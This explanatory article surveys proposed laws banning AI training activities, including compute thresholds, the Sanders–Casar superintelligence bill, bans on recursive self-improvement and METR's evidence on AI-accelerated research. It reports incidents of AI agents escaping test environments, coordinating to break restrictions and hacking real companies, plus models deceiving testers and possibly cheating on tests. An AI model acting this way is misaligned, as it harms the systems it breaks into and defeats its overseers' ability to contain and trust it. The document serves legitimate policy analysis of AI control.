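# Legal prohibitions on specific AI training activities

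## What a ban on an AI training activity would forbid

A legal prohibition on an AI training activity makes it unlawful to create or alter an AI model in a specified way. The rule might forbid training runs above a certain size, using one model to build a more capable successor, or training on data chosen to make a model good at causing harm. Such a ban applies before the company releases the model and before the model has helped or harmed anyone. Most AI law applies later, to what companies sell, what they report to regulators and what people do with the product.

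No law in force in early December 2026 appears to forbid training frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far) on the basis of size or method. The evidence for this is good for United States federal law. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 4 December 2026) found no consensus in Congress on the core ideas of any AI statute. The claim is weaker for the American states, Britain, China and the European Union, because it rests on the lack of a known counterexample. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold of 10^25 operations of training computation, but a developer who crosses it may continue training and takes on duties of notification, testing and incident reporting.

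### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training means adjusting these numbers using data or feedback, and a training run is one continuous process of doing this.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, software calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weight slightly to reduce that error. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a dependable assistant.

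In reinforcement learning, the model tries a maths problem or a programming job, a program or a person scores the result, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small, carefully chosen dataset, to give it a skill or manner it lacked. In distillation, a developer trains one model, often a smaller one, to reproduce a strong model's answers to many questions. The two models may belong to different companies.

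A lawmaker could apply a rule at any of these points, and the choice determines whom the rule binds. Frontier pretraining uses thousands of chips for weeks, so a rule on the largest runs binds a handful of companies with very large data centres. A rule on reinforcement learning would have to depend on the tasks and the scoring, since the same technique can make a model better at proving theorems or at breaking into computers. Fine-tuning needs so little equipment that a rule on it binds universities, small firms and hobbyists who have downloaded someone else's model. A rule on distillation could restrict the developer who trains the copy or the company whose model supplied the answers. Lawmakers could also regulate the chips and buildings used for training, or the release of the trained model, instead of training itself.

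Size appeals to legislators partly because engineers can estimate it before a run begins. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the usual estimate for pretraining is:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations needed to train each parameter on one token. The model uses the parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and working out the correction to that parameter then takes about four more operations.

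Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10^13) takes about 10^25 FLOP, which is six times the product of those two numbers. One chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, would need nearly 800 years to finish the run, and ten thousand such chips would need about a month. A threshold on total FLOP constrains only the product, so a model half as large trained on twice as many tokens would use the same amount.

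The formula is rough. It leaves out some operations that need more compute as the text gets longer. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, one should count only those active parameters. The formula fits reinforcement learning badly because the model first has to generate attempts, many of which developers discard.

Fine-tuning the same 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take about 6 × 10^19 operations, or 1/167,000 of the original run. Whether a statute covers that fine-tuning can therefore depend on whether it counts only the operations in the current run or all those used to train the model so far. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, seems to take the cumulative approach. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, in The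 Standard, reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune one during a pause. A student's short fine-tuning run could then fall under the same rule as a month-long run that uses a whole data centre.

### The parts of a prohibition

A ban on an AI training activity has to specify an act and the thing acted on. The act could be training, fine-tuning or distilling a model, and perhaps also attempting or paying for any of these. Drafters can describe the model by its size, its capabilities or its training data.

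Committing the forbidden act is rarely enough for a conviction for a serious crime. Courts usually also consider the accused's mental state, meaning what that person knew, intended or disregarded. Suppose a company starts a training run that it expects to stay below a forbidden level of capability, but the finished model exceeds it. If the offence requires intent, nobody has committed it. If recklessness is enough, a court would ask whether the managers knew of a substantial risk of crossing the line and went ahead without good reason. Under strict liability, mental state is irrelevant, and exceeding the limit is enough for a conviction. The required mental state matters more for AI than for most regulated technology because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. The Sanders–Casar bill uses recklessness as the standard for its heaviest penalties. According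 to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide, these penalties would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals acting outside any company.

Exceptions allow some conduct that the ban would otherwise forbid. A legislature might exempt military work, small academic experiments, or the deliberate training of a dangerous model to study the danger. A wide exemption can leave very little forbidden, but a ban with no exemptions may outlaw the research that would make models safer.

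A prohibition can be permanent, run to a fixed date, or last until some event occurs. Penalties include fines, loss of permission to operate, and prison (up to 20 years in the Sanders–Casar bill). A company can also be forced to dissolve, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office called the "corporate death penalty" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

People use the word "ban" for several legal instruments that work differently. A ban in the strict sense makes an activity unlawful, and no official can permit it. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. Sanders's U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), proposed in March 2026, would halt construction rather than training until Congress enacted legislation to safeguard the public from the dangers of AI. If Congress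 never enacted such legislation, the moratorium would continue indefinitely, as a ban would.

A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful without official permission. How strict it is depends on who grants permission and what test they apply, and if the regulator refuses every application, the requirement has the same effect as a ban. A duty to disclose is much lighter, since the developer may train anything as long as it reports the run, the test results or the accidents.

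One bill can combine these instruments. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (roughly, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks), pause the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. By contrast, President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, as The Standard notes.

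### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that OpenAI later acknowledged the agents had also got into four other publicly available services. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, more than 1,000 agents found their own way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions.

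Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by third parties and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave the model internet access.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and presented it as a response to these events. Their case has a step that needs defending. All of the incidents that MeriTalk describes happened while companies were testing finished or nearly finished models, so a law against large training runs would have prevented them only by preventing the models from being built. The sponsors accept this, arguing that if companies cannot contain the systems they already have, they should not build stronger ones. Someone who blames poor test environments would regulate only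 the testing.

The sponsors also complain that AI companies have broken their promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said that they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and Sanders's office charged in September that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. That charge now needs some qualification, because Anthropic announced in late November that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But the delay is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it. The accord that six technology chief executives signed with Trump in September is also voluntary.

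Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they took at least 54 Senate seats and, on an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats. From January 2027 they will run the committees, which lets them call hearings, subpoena executives and decide which bills come up.

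As National Law Review explained in *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, most legislation still needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. He had already vowed to veto bills from a Democratic Congress, the Associated Press reported in *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. He has also written that he is "100% in favor" of "Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On the early counts, Democrats would need as many as 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted to override.

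National Law Review found lawmakers divided over licensing, liability, taxation and a federal charter for AI firms like the one banks have. The leading proposals that the Associated Press listed in December were safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reports, transparency rules and a "kill switch" for stopping a system after a breach. None of these would by itself make a training run unlawful. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in the new session, according to the Common Dreams article *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. His caucus will then be in the majority, but the bill is still some way short of majority support.

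Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, argued that a crisis might build enough support for AI rules to overcome the president's opposition, and that Democrats could attach such rules to the routine bills that Congress must pass every year (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, but this finding doesn't identify which activities a law should forbid.

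There are four competing views on what the law should forbid. Sanders, Casar and their allies would ban training by size and capability, permanently prohibiting superintelligence and halting the largest runs until a regulator is ready. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would restrict the use of new frontier models to improve later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model this way. A purpose-based ban would make it an offence, regardless of size or method, to train a model for a harmful end, such as designing a pathogen, or on data selected to serve that end. Many of the Democrats now drafting bills would leave training lawful and regulate risk and release through pre-release audits, compulsory incident reports and liability for the harm that a model causes.

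## The case for banning training runs by size and capability

The first argument for forbidding the largest training runs is that a model can do harm before its developer offers it to the public, and rules on release don't address that period. Companies use a new model internally long before release. Staff connect it to tools, test what it can do and set it to work on the company's own code. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came out of an internal test, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. A thief could also copy the weights from a company's servers before the model is released.

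Release rules also depend on regulators being able to withdraw a system. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, a regulator can order the company to switch it off. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, a clip of the congressman's remarks, Casar describes superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. Inspecting such a system a week before its release would be too late, because it might already mislead the inspector or copy itself to other computers. On this view, people are sure to be in control only until the training run begins.

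This argument assumes that training on roughly the present path could produce such a machine, and some of the people who build these models think it could. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's Safety Systems team said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, the Los Angeles Times reported. Both endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. A few endorsements don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, but Sanders doesn't think Congress should wait for certainty. He told reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than a grandfather "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams.

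There is also a practical argument for banning the largest runs, which are few and need equipment that is hard to hide. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 H100 chips for nearly five months. Only a few companies own that many chips, and the buildings housing them draw as much electricity as a small city, so an enforcement agency would have a short list of sites to watch (how well it could watch them is a separate problem). The argument weakens as the legal threshold drops. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which hundreds of companies could pay.

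### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

In March 2023, more than 1,000 executives, scientists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. They asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading lab stopped, and Musk launched an AI company that summer. The proposal would have been hard to turn into law because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it had used to train GPT-4.

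The same institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks, as well as Wozniak, Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. Sanders quoted both documents in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

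Strictly, the statement asks for a moratorium, since it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition. On 3 September 2026, Sanders called for a permanent ban. He was the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Landes pointed out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to pass another law to undo his ban.

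### The definition of superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Standard reports that the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, wants Democrats to put the proposal at the top of their agenda on the first day of the next Congress.

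The permanent ban depends on what a system can do. Size matters only to the temporary pause and to the licensing that follows it.

A system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. One compares its mental abilities with those of people, and the other is whether it could destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, sets a lower bar than the release they issued with the bill three weeks later, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted.

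| Part of the definition | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with human performance | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Abilities that someone could easily add to the system | Count towards the definition | No mention |
| Threat to humanity | Planning and carrying out its disempowerment, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Destroying or disempowering it, including by overthrowing the federal government |

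Dropping "match" probably matters most. Many researchers use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a system that equals people across a broad range of tasks, so the 3 September wording would have banned AGI as well. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model the same day. According to Axios, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If the summary had been law, prosecutors could have used his statement as evidence.

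The phrase about easy modification would have covered a model whose developer had suppressed its strongest abilities, if a short fine-tuning run could restore them. Without it, a developer could argue that a model kept just below the threshold is lawful, even though a customer could raise it above the threshold in an afternoon.

The destruction test doesn't require comparing a system with people. A narrow system that could design a lethal virus and arrange its release might meet the test while doing nothing else well. Since the test concerns ability, a company couldn't defend itself by showing that its system had no tendency to do such things. But nobody can check the ability by letting a system use it, so a court would have to rely on what experts infer from smaller, safer experiments.

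### Whether existing models already fall under the ban

Critics can object that the definition may already cover models on the market. Whether it does depends on whose "human cognitive performance" sets the standard, which the sponsors' published summaries do not specify. A leading model in 2026 does better than an average adult at law exams, translation, programming and arguably most university subjects. It is much harder to argue that the same model beats the best specialist in each of those fields, or that it can do the specialist's whole job for a year.

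The stricter reading fits the sponsors' purpose better. They describe superintelligence as something companies are racing to build, which would make little sense if the companies were already selling it. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. This seems to be the closest either sponsor has come to a reply, and it concerns the pause more than the definition. Adding a sentence to the bill that names the standard, such as leading experts in each field, would solve the problem.

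The objection is much stronger against another clause of the bill, which would forbid systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning abilities that could help someone build a superintelligence or that suggest one is near. Roll Call's examples are the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and for systems to modify their own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report on the draft, also lists evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors, which build the next ones in turn).

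The sponsors say that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Researchers have also caught several companies' models deceiving their testers. Read literally, the clause would permanently outlaw some of today's leading models, even if no court ever called them superintelligent.

Accounts of the bill differ on how strictly it treats a system's ability to change its own functions. Roll Call and HK01 describe a ban, while The Standard describes a restriction. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes this ability as a warning sign to watch for. If the clause leads only to closer monitoring, it would not ban current models.

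If the clause is a ban, Casar seems willing to accept the result. In the statement the Orlando Advocate reprinted, he said the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities, such as the capacity to develop biochemical weapons or new AI in place of humans. The sponsors would also have the new Department of Artificial Intelligence supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep its model by removing the forbidden skill. That would work only if the removal lasted, and although developers can suppress a skill with further training, it often comes back when someone fine-tunes the model again.

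### The pause at 10^25 operations

The House bill counts "integer or floating-point operations" towards its threshold. Integers and floating-point numbers are two ways of representing numbers in a computer, and developers can do much of the arithmetic of training in either, so counting both stops a company from avoiding the threshold by switching formats. The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, which partly addresses the problem that any fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve, though no one could adjust it until a secretary was in office.

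The threshold is low by current standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of training runs, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The pause would therefore cover nearly every leading model of the past three years and its successors. During the pause, companies could not deploy covered systems that they had not yet released. Models already on sale could apparently stay on sale, but companies could not modify or fine-tune them.

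Freezing existing models would harm safety in some ways. Developers repair a model largely by training it further. If users discovered a way to make a released model write malicious software, its developer could not fine-tune the fault away during the pause, and would have to put filters around the model or withdraw it. Academics who fine-tune large, freely available models to study how they go wrong would also have to stop. An exemption for repairs would help, though a company could then describe almost any improvement as a repair. A supporter of the bill could fairly reply that a few months with imperfect filters is worth accepting if the alternative is a system that no one can control.

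That reply depends on the pause being short. The pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Whoever controls the government would decide how long that takes, since, as HK01 notes, the president would appoint the secretary. Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence", so he would have strong reason to staff the department quickly, issue weak rules and end the pause within months.

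If a ban on training lasts until a regulator is "fully staffed", a hostile Senate or a shortage of money could prolong it. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and the Senate took two more years to confirm its first director. "Fully staffed" is also an awkward condition for ending a criminal prohibition, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. A company that resumed training might have to argue in court that the ban had ended even though some posts were unfilled.

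After the pause, frontier training would be legal again with permission. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, Tom's Guide reports. This part of the bill is close to what supporters of licensing already want, except that a pause would come first.

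The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. This power would be useful against a system that had only just met the definition by comparison with humans and was running harmlessly in a data centre, but by the sponsors' own reasoning it would come too late against the kind of machine Casar describes. The permanent ban therefore has to work by deterrence, which depends heavily on the penalties.

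### Who would face punishment

The ban would apply to many people besides the engineers who run the training. Tom's Guide lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing a superintelligence as forbidden acts, and HK01 adds owning or funding one, so an investor could also break the law. The penalties also apply to anyone who tries to violate or circumvent the bans and pauses, which might cover a company that splits one large run among several subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold.

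According to HK01, the bill sets prison terms for reckless decision-makers and individuals outside any company, and bans staff who do not make the decisions from the AI industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. Under the "corporate death penalty", it would also be dissolved, lose its charter and never be able to do business again, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

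In their summary, the sponsors compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison captures their reasoning well, since building a bomb is a crime even if it never explodes. It is less useful for deciding who is guilty, because a bomb-maker knows what he is making, while a lab may not know what a large training run will produce. The recklessness standard reduces this problem, but managers would still have to guess how much risk a jury would tolerate.

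The ten-year industry ban may influence behaviour more than the prison terms. Few people know how to run the largest training jobs, and almost all work for a small number of employers. The prospect of losing a career would give an engineer a strong personal reason to refuse or report an unlawful instruction.

### A stricter international draft

An American law can't stop a laboratory in Shanghai. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries and to use export controls, and Sanders has pointed to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, largely because training might move abroad. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors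 deserved credit but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned for two decades that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, have drafted such a deal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their limits on computation are much tighter than those in the Sanders–Casar bill:

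| Operations in a training run | Status under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Unrestricted |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Lawful, with advance declaration and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

A separate ban covers further training of a finished model when that training uses more than 10^23 operations. Reinforcement learning and similar methods can make an existing model much more capable with a fraction of its original computation, so a single limit for both initial and further training would leave a large gap.

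The general ban's threshold is a tenth of the American bill's and hundreds of times smaller than the largest training runs of 2025. It is set low to leave a safety margin, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from fewer operations, and nobody knows how few would be enough for superintelligence. Monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, instead of banning them, keeps smaller, useful models legal and gives inspectors a chance to notice when someone has split a large run into pieces.

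The draft also requires anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to keep it in a monitored facility. This supports the limits on training, because someone who stayed under the chip limit could not get far just by running the chips for longer. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24.

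Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. Their agreement would forbid work that advances AI towards superintelligence, including research into training capable models with less computation. It would also forbid work that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for training one model across many small, scattered sites. More efficient training would weaken a cap on computation. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of ten, a training run within a cap of 10^24 could achieve what used to take 10^25, and a second tenfold cut would raise that to 10^26.

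The ban on efficiency research would restrict freedom more than any other part of the proposal. A cap on data centres affects a few companies, but this ban would apply to university departments, published papers and experiments on a single machine. Much of the research is ordinary computer science. The Sanders–Casar bill mostly avoids this problem by restricting systems rather than ideas, but researchers would remain free to undermine its threshold by finding more efficient methods. The secretary could lower the threshold each year, but only in reaction to their results.

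Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if countries adopted it now. They concede that new methods could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### The moratorium on data centres

Sanders tried a less direct approach before he proposed banning superintelligence. On 25 March 2026, he introduced a moratorium bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 4214, that would leave training lawful but stop companies from building or upgrading the data centres they use for it. An inspector can check a building site far more easily than the capabilities of an unfinished model.

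The moratorium would apply to any site that companies use to develop or operate AI models at scale. It would also apply to any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, even if its owner never trains a model there. Twenty megawatts can power roughly 14,000 H100 chips along with their cooling and other equipment, and those chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about three weeks. So the power limit in the March bill and the computation limit in the September bill are set at about the same scale.

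The moratorium would not immediately prevent dangerous training, because it would leave existing data centres running and the largest companies already have enough chips for runs far above 10^25. It would constrain them only gradually, as they came to want more computation than they had. It would also restrict the running of finished models, which uses much of the same equipment, whereas the September bill mostly would not. To deter companies from building elsewhere, Sanders added a ban on exporting computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws.

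Under the U.S. Senate draft, the moratorium would end only after Congress had passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers from displacement and sharing the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change, and they would need the consent of local communities. Congress would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Few of these conditions concern whether a training run is dangerous, though they reflect what many voters dislike about the industry. In November, Americans voted on roughly 45 local measures about data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to figures Landes cites. Their main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence that the same voters would support a ban on training.

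## The case for banning self-improvement and other training methods

A cap on computation applies equally to every large run, whether the developer wants a better weather model or a system to replace its own researchers. Some lawmakers and company heads would instead restrict the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems faster than people can check the results. Under such a rule, a huge run that people plan, supervise and then study for months could stay lawful, while a much smaller run that a model managed from start to finish could be illegal.

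The main argument for a ban is that self-improvement could produce new models faster than people can test them carefully. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without help, spent 78 days at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying only whether AI was speeding up the company's research. If a new model arrives every few weeks, and each helps to build the next, nobody will understand one model before its successor is running. If a model has learned to cheat on programming tests without its developers noticing, and it also writes the tests for the next model, the fault can pass to later models.

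### How the loop works

A model can take over four of the jobs that AI researchers do. It can write the code that feeds data to the chips and carries out the training. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), though that figure comes from Anthropic and doesn't measure how important the code is. A model can also design experiments, for example by proposing a new way to order the training data, trying it on a small model and comparing the results. It can produce training data, such as maths problems with worked answers, and it can score its successor's attempts during reinforcement learning.

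The successor then takes over the same jobs and does them faster or better. For now, people choose the goals, read the results and approve the expensive runs. The process becomes fully automated once people no longer do these tasks.

A simple calculation shows why people worry about the speed of self-improvement. If the first generation takes 180 days to build and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the first six take about 354 days in total. The sixth takes less than six days, and the total never reaches 360 days however many more follow. In practice, chip shortages and slow experiments would disrupt this pattern. But if the law made every new model wait 60 days before working on its successor, and no research went on in the meantime, every later generation would take at least 60 days.

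The proposals would apply at different points. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would ban the closed loop. Dario Amodei's waiting period would apply at the handover, before a new model starts on all four jobs. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also favour a cap on the computation that companies spend on AI research, which would mostly restrict experiments. A rule against training on a model's written reasoning would apply to the scoring.

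### METR's evidence that the loop has started

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best public evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research and development. METR saw data on training, computation and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. It compared the rate at which Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

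Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure might be from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. What used to be a year's progress would take a little over six months at a speed-up of 1.9, or about nine months at 1.3.

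The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The index consists of tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Employees voting informally on Slack thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those votes as very weak evidence. One person's faster work also doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

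Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving other developers a roadmap. His reason is plausible, but it would also suit a company that wanted to protect a commercial lead. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, including that AI was speeding up the research.

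Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the project.

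Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, and that AI was not yet making its main contributions on its own. A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement would therefore have prevented little or none of the acceleration that METR measured. To slow that acceleration, a law would have to restrict research that people still direct.

### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

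Khanna told CNBC in late September that he planned to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act. No one seems to have reported its introduction by early December, and even if he did introduce it, it would lapse in January like the Sanders–Casar bill. The public knows its terms only from a summary he gave CNBC.

Ro Khanna's planned bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026). The second kind need not involve training, since an agent could disable a shutdown control by editing a file.

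The published summary doesn't specify how much human involvement would exempt a system from the first part of the ban. Common Dreams describes the target as AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives "without human input". Under that description, the ban might not apply to a laboratory where a manager approves each run and models do everything else. Read more broadly, the ban could cover Anthropic's everyday use of Claude to write training code.

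The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, audit them and set standards for test environments and kill switches. Developers would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

Employees would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroyed civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. Stan doesn't list running a self-improvement loop as a crime, although the full text might include it. The listed offences are at least easier to prove, since a prosecutor can show that someone switched off a log without showing what a model would have become. But "knowingly" is harder to prove than recklessness, the standard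 in the Sanders–Casar bill, because a manager who avoided asking whether a system had approval might escape liability.

Khanna consulted the safety non-profits METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research. Abdul El-Sayed, then the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, also proposed a ban on self-improvement, together with a cabinet-level agency, according to Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*. Republican leaders oppose compulsory rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNBC that he hoped any safeguards would be voluntary, and in an earlier interview he called Congress "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology.

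By December, Khanna was also arguing for a global pause on recursive self-improvement as part of a treaty with China. He admitted that such a treaty wouldn't happen soon with Trump in the White House, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*.

### Amodei's waiting period

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. But he thinks full recursive self-improvement would be dangerous, and he proposed a statutory waiting period during which nobody could use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait would last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. He compared it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor without shutting it down.

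Strictly, this is a ban on using a model for a particular purpose, since the company could still train new models with older tools. The proposal has two advantages over banning a closed loop. First, nobody has to decide how much human involvement is enough, because the waiting period applies whether one engineer or a thousand supervise the work. Second, outside assessors get time to study a model before it starts to shape its successor. METR's 78 days at Anthropic fall within the proposed range, so the waiting period seems long enough for about one serious investigation.

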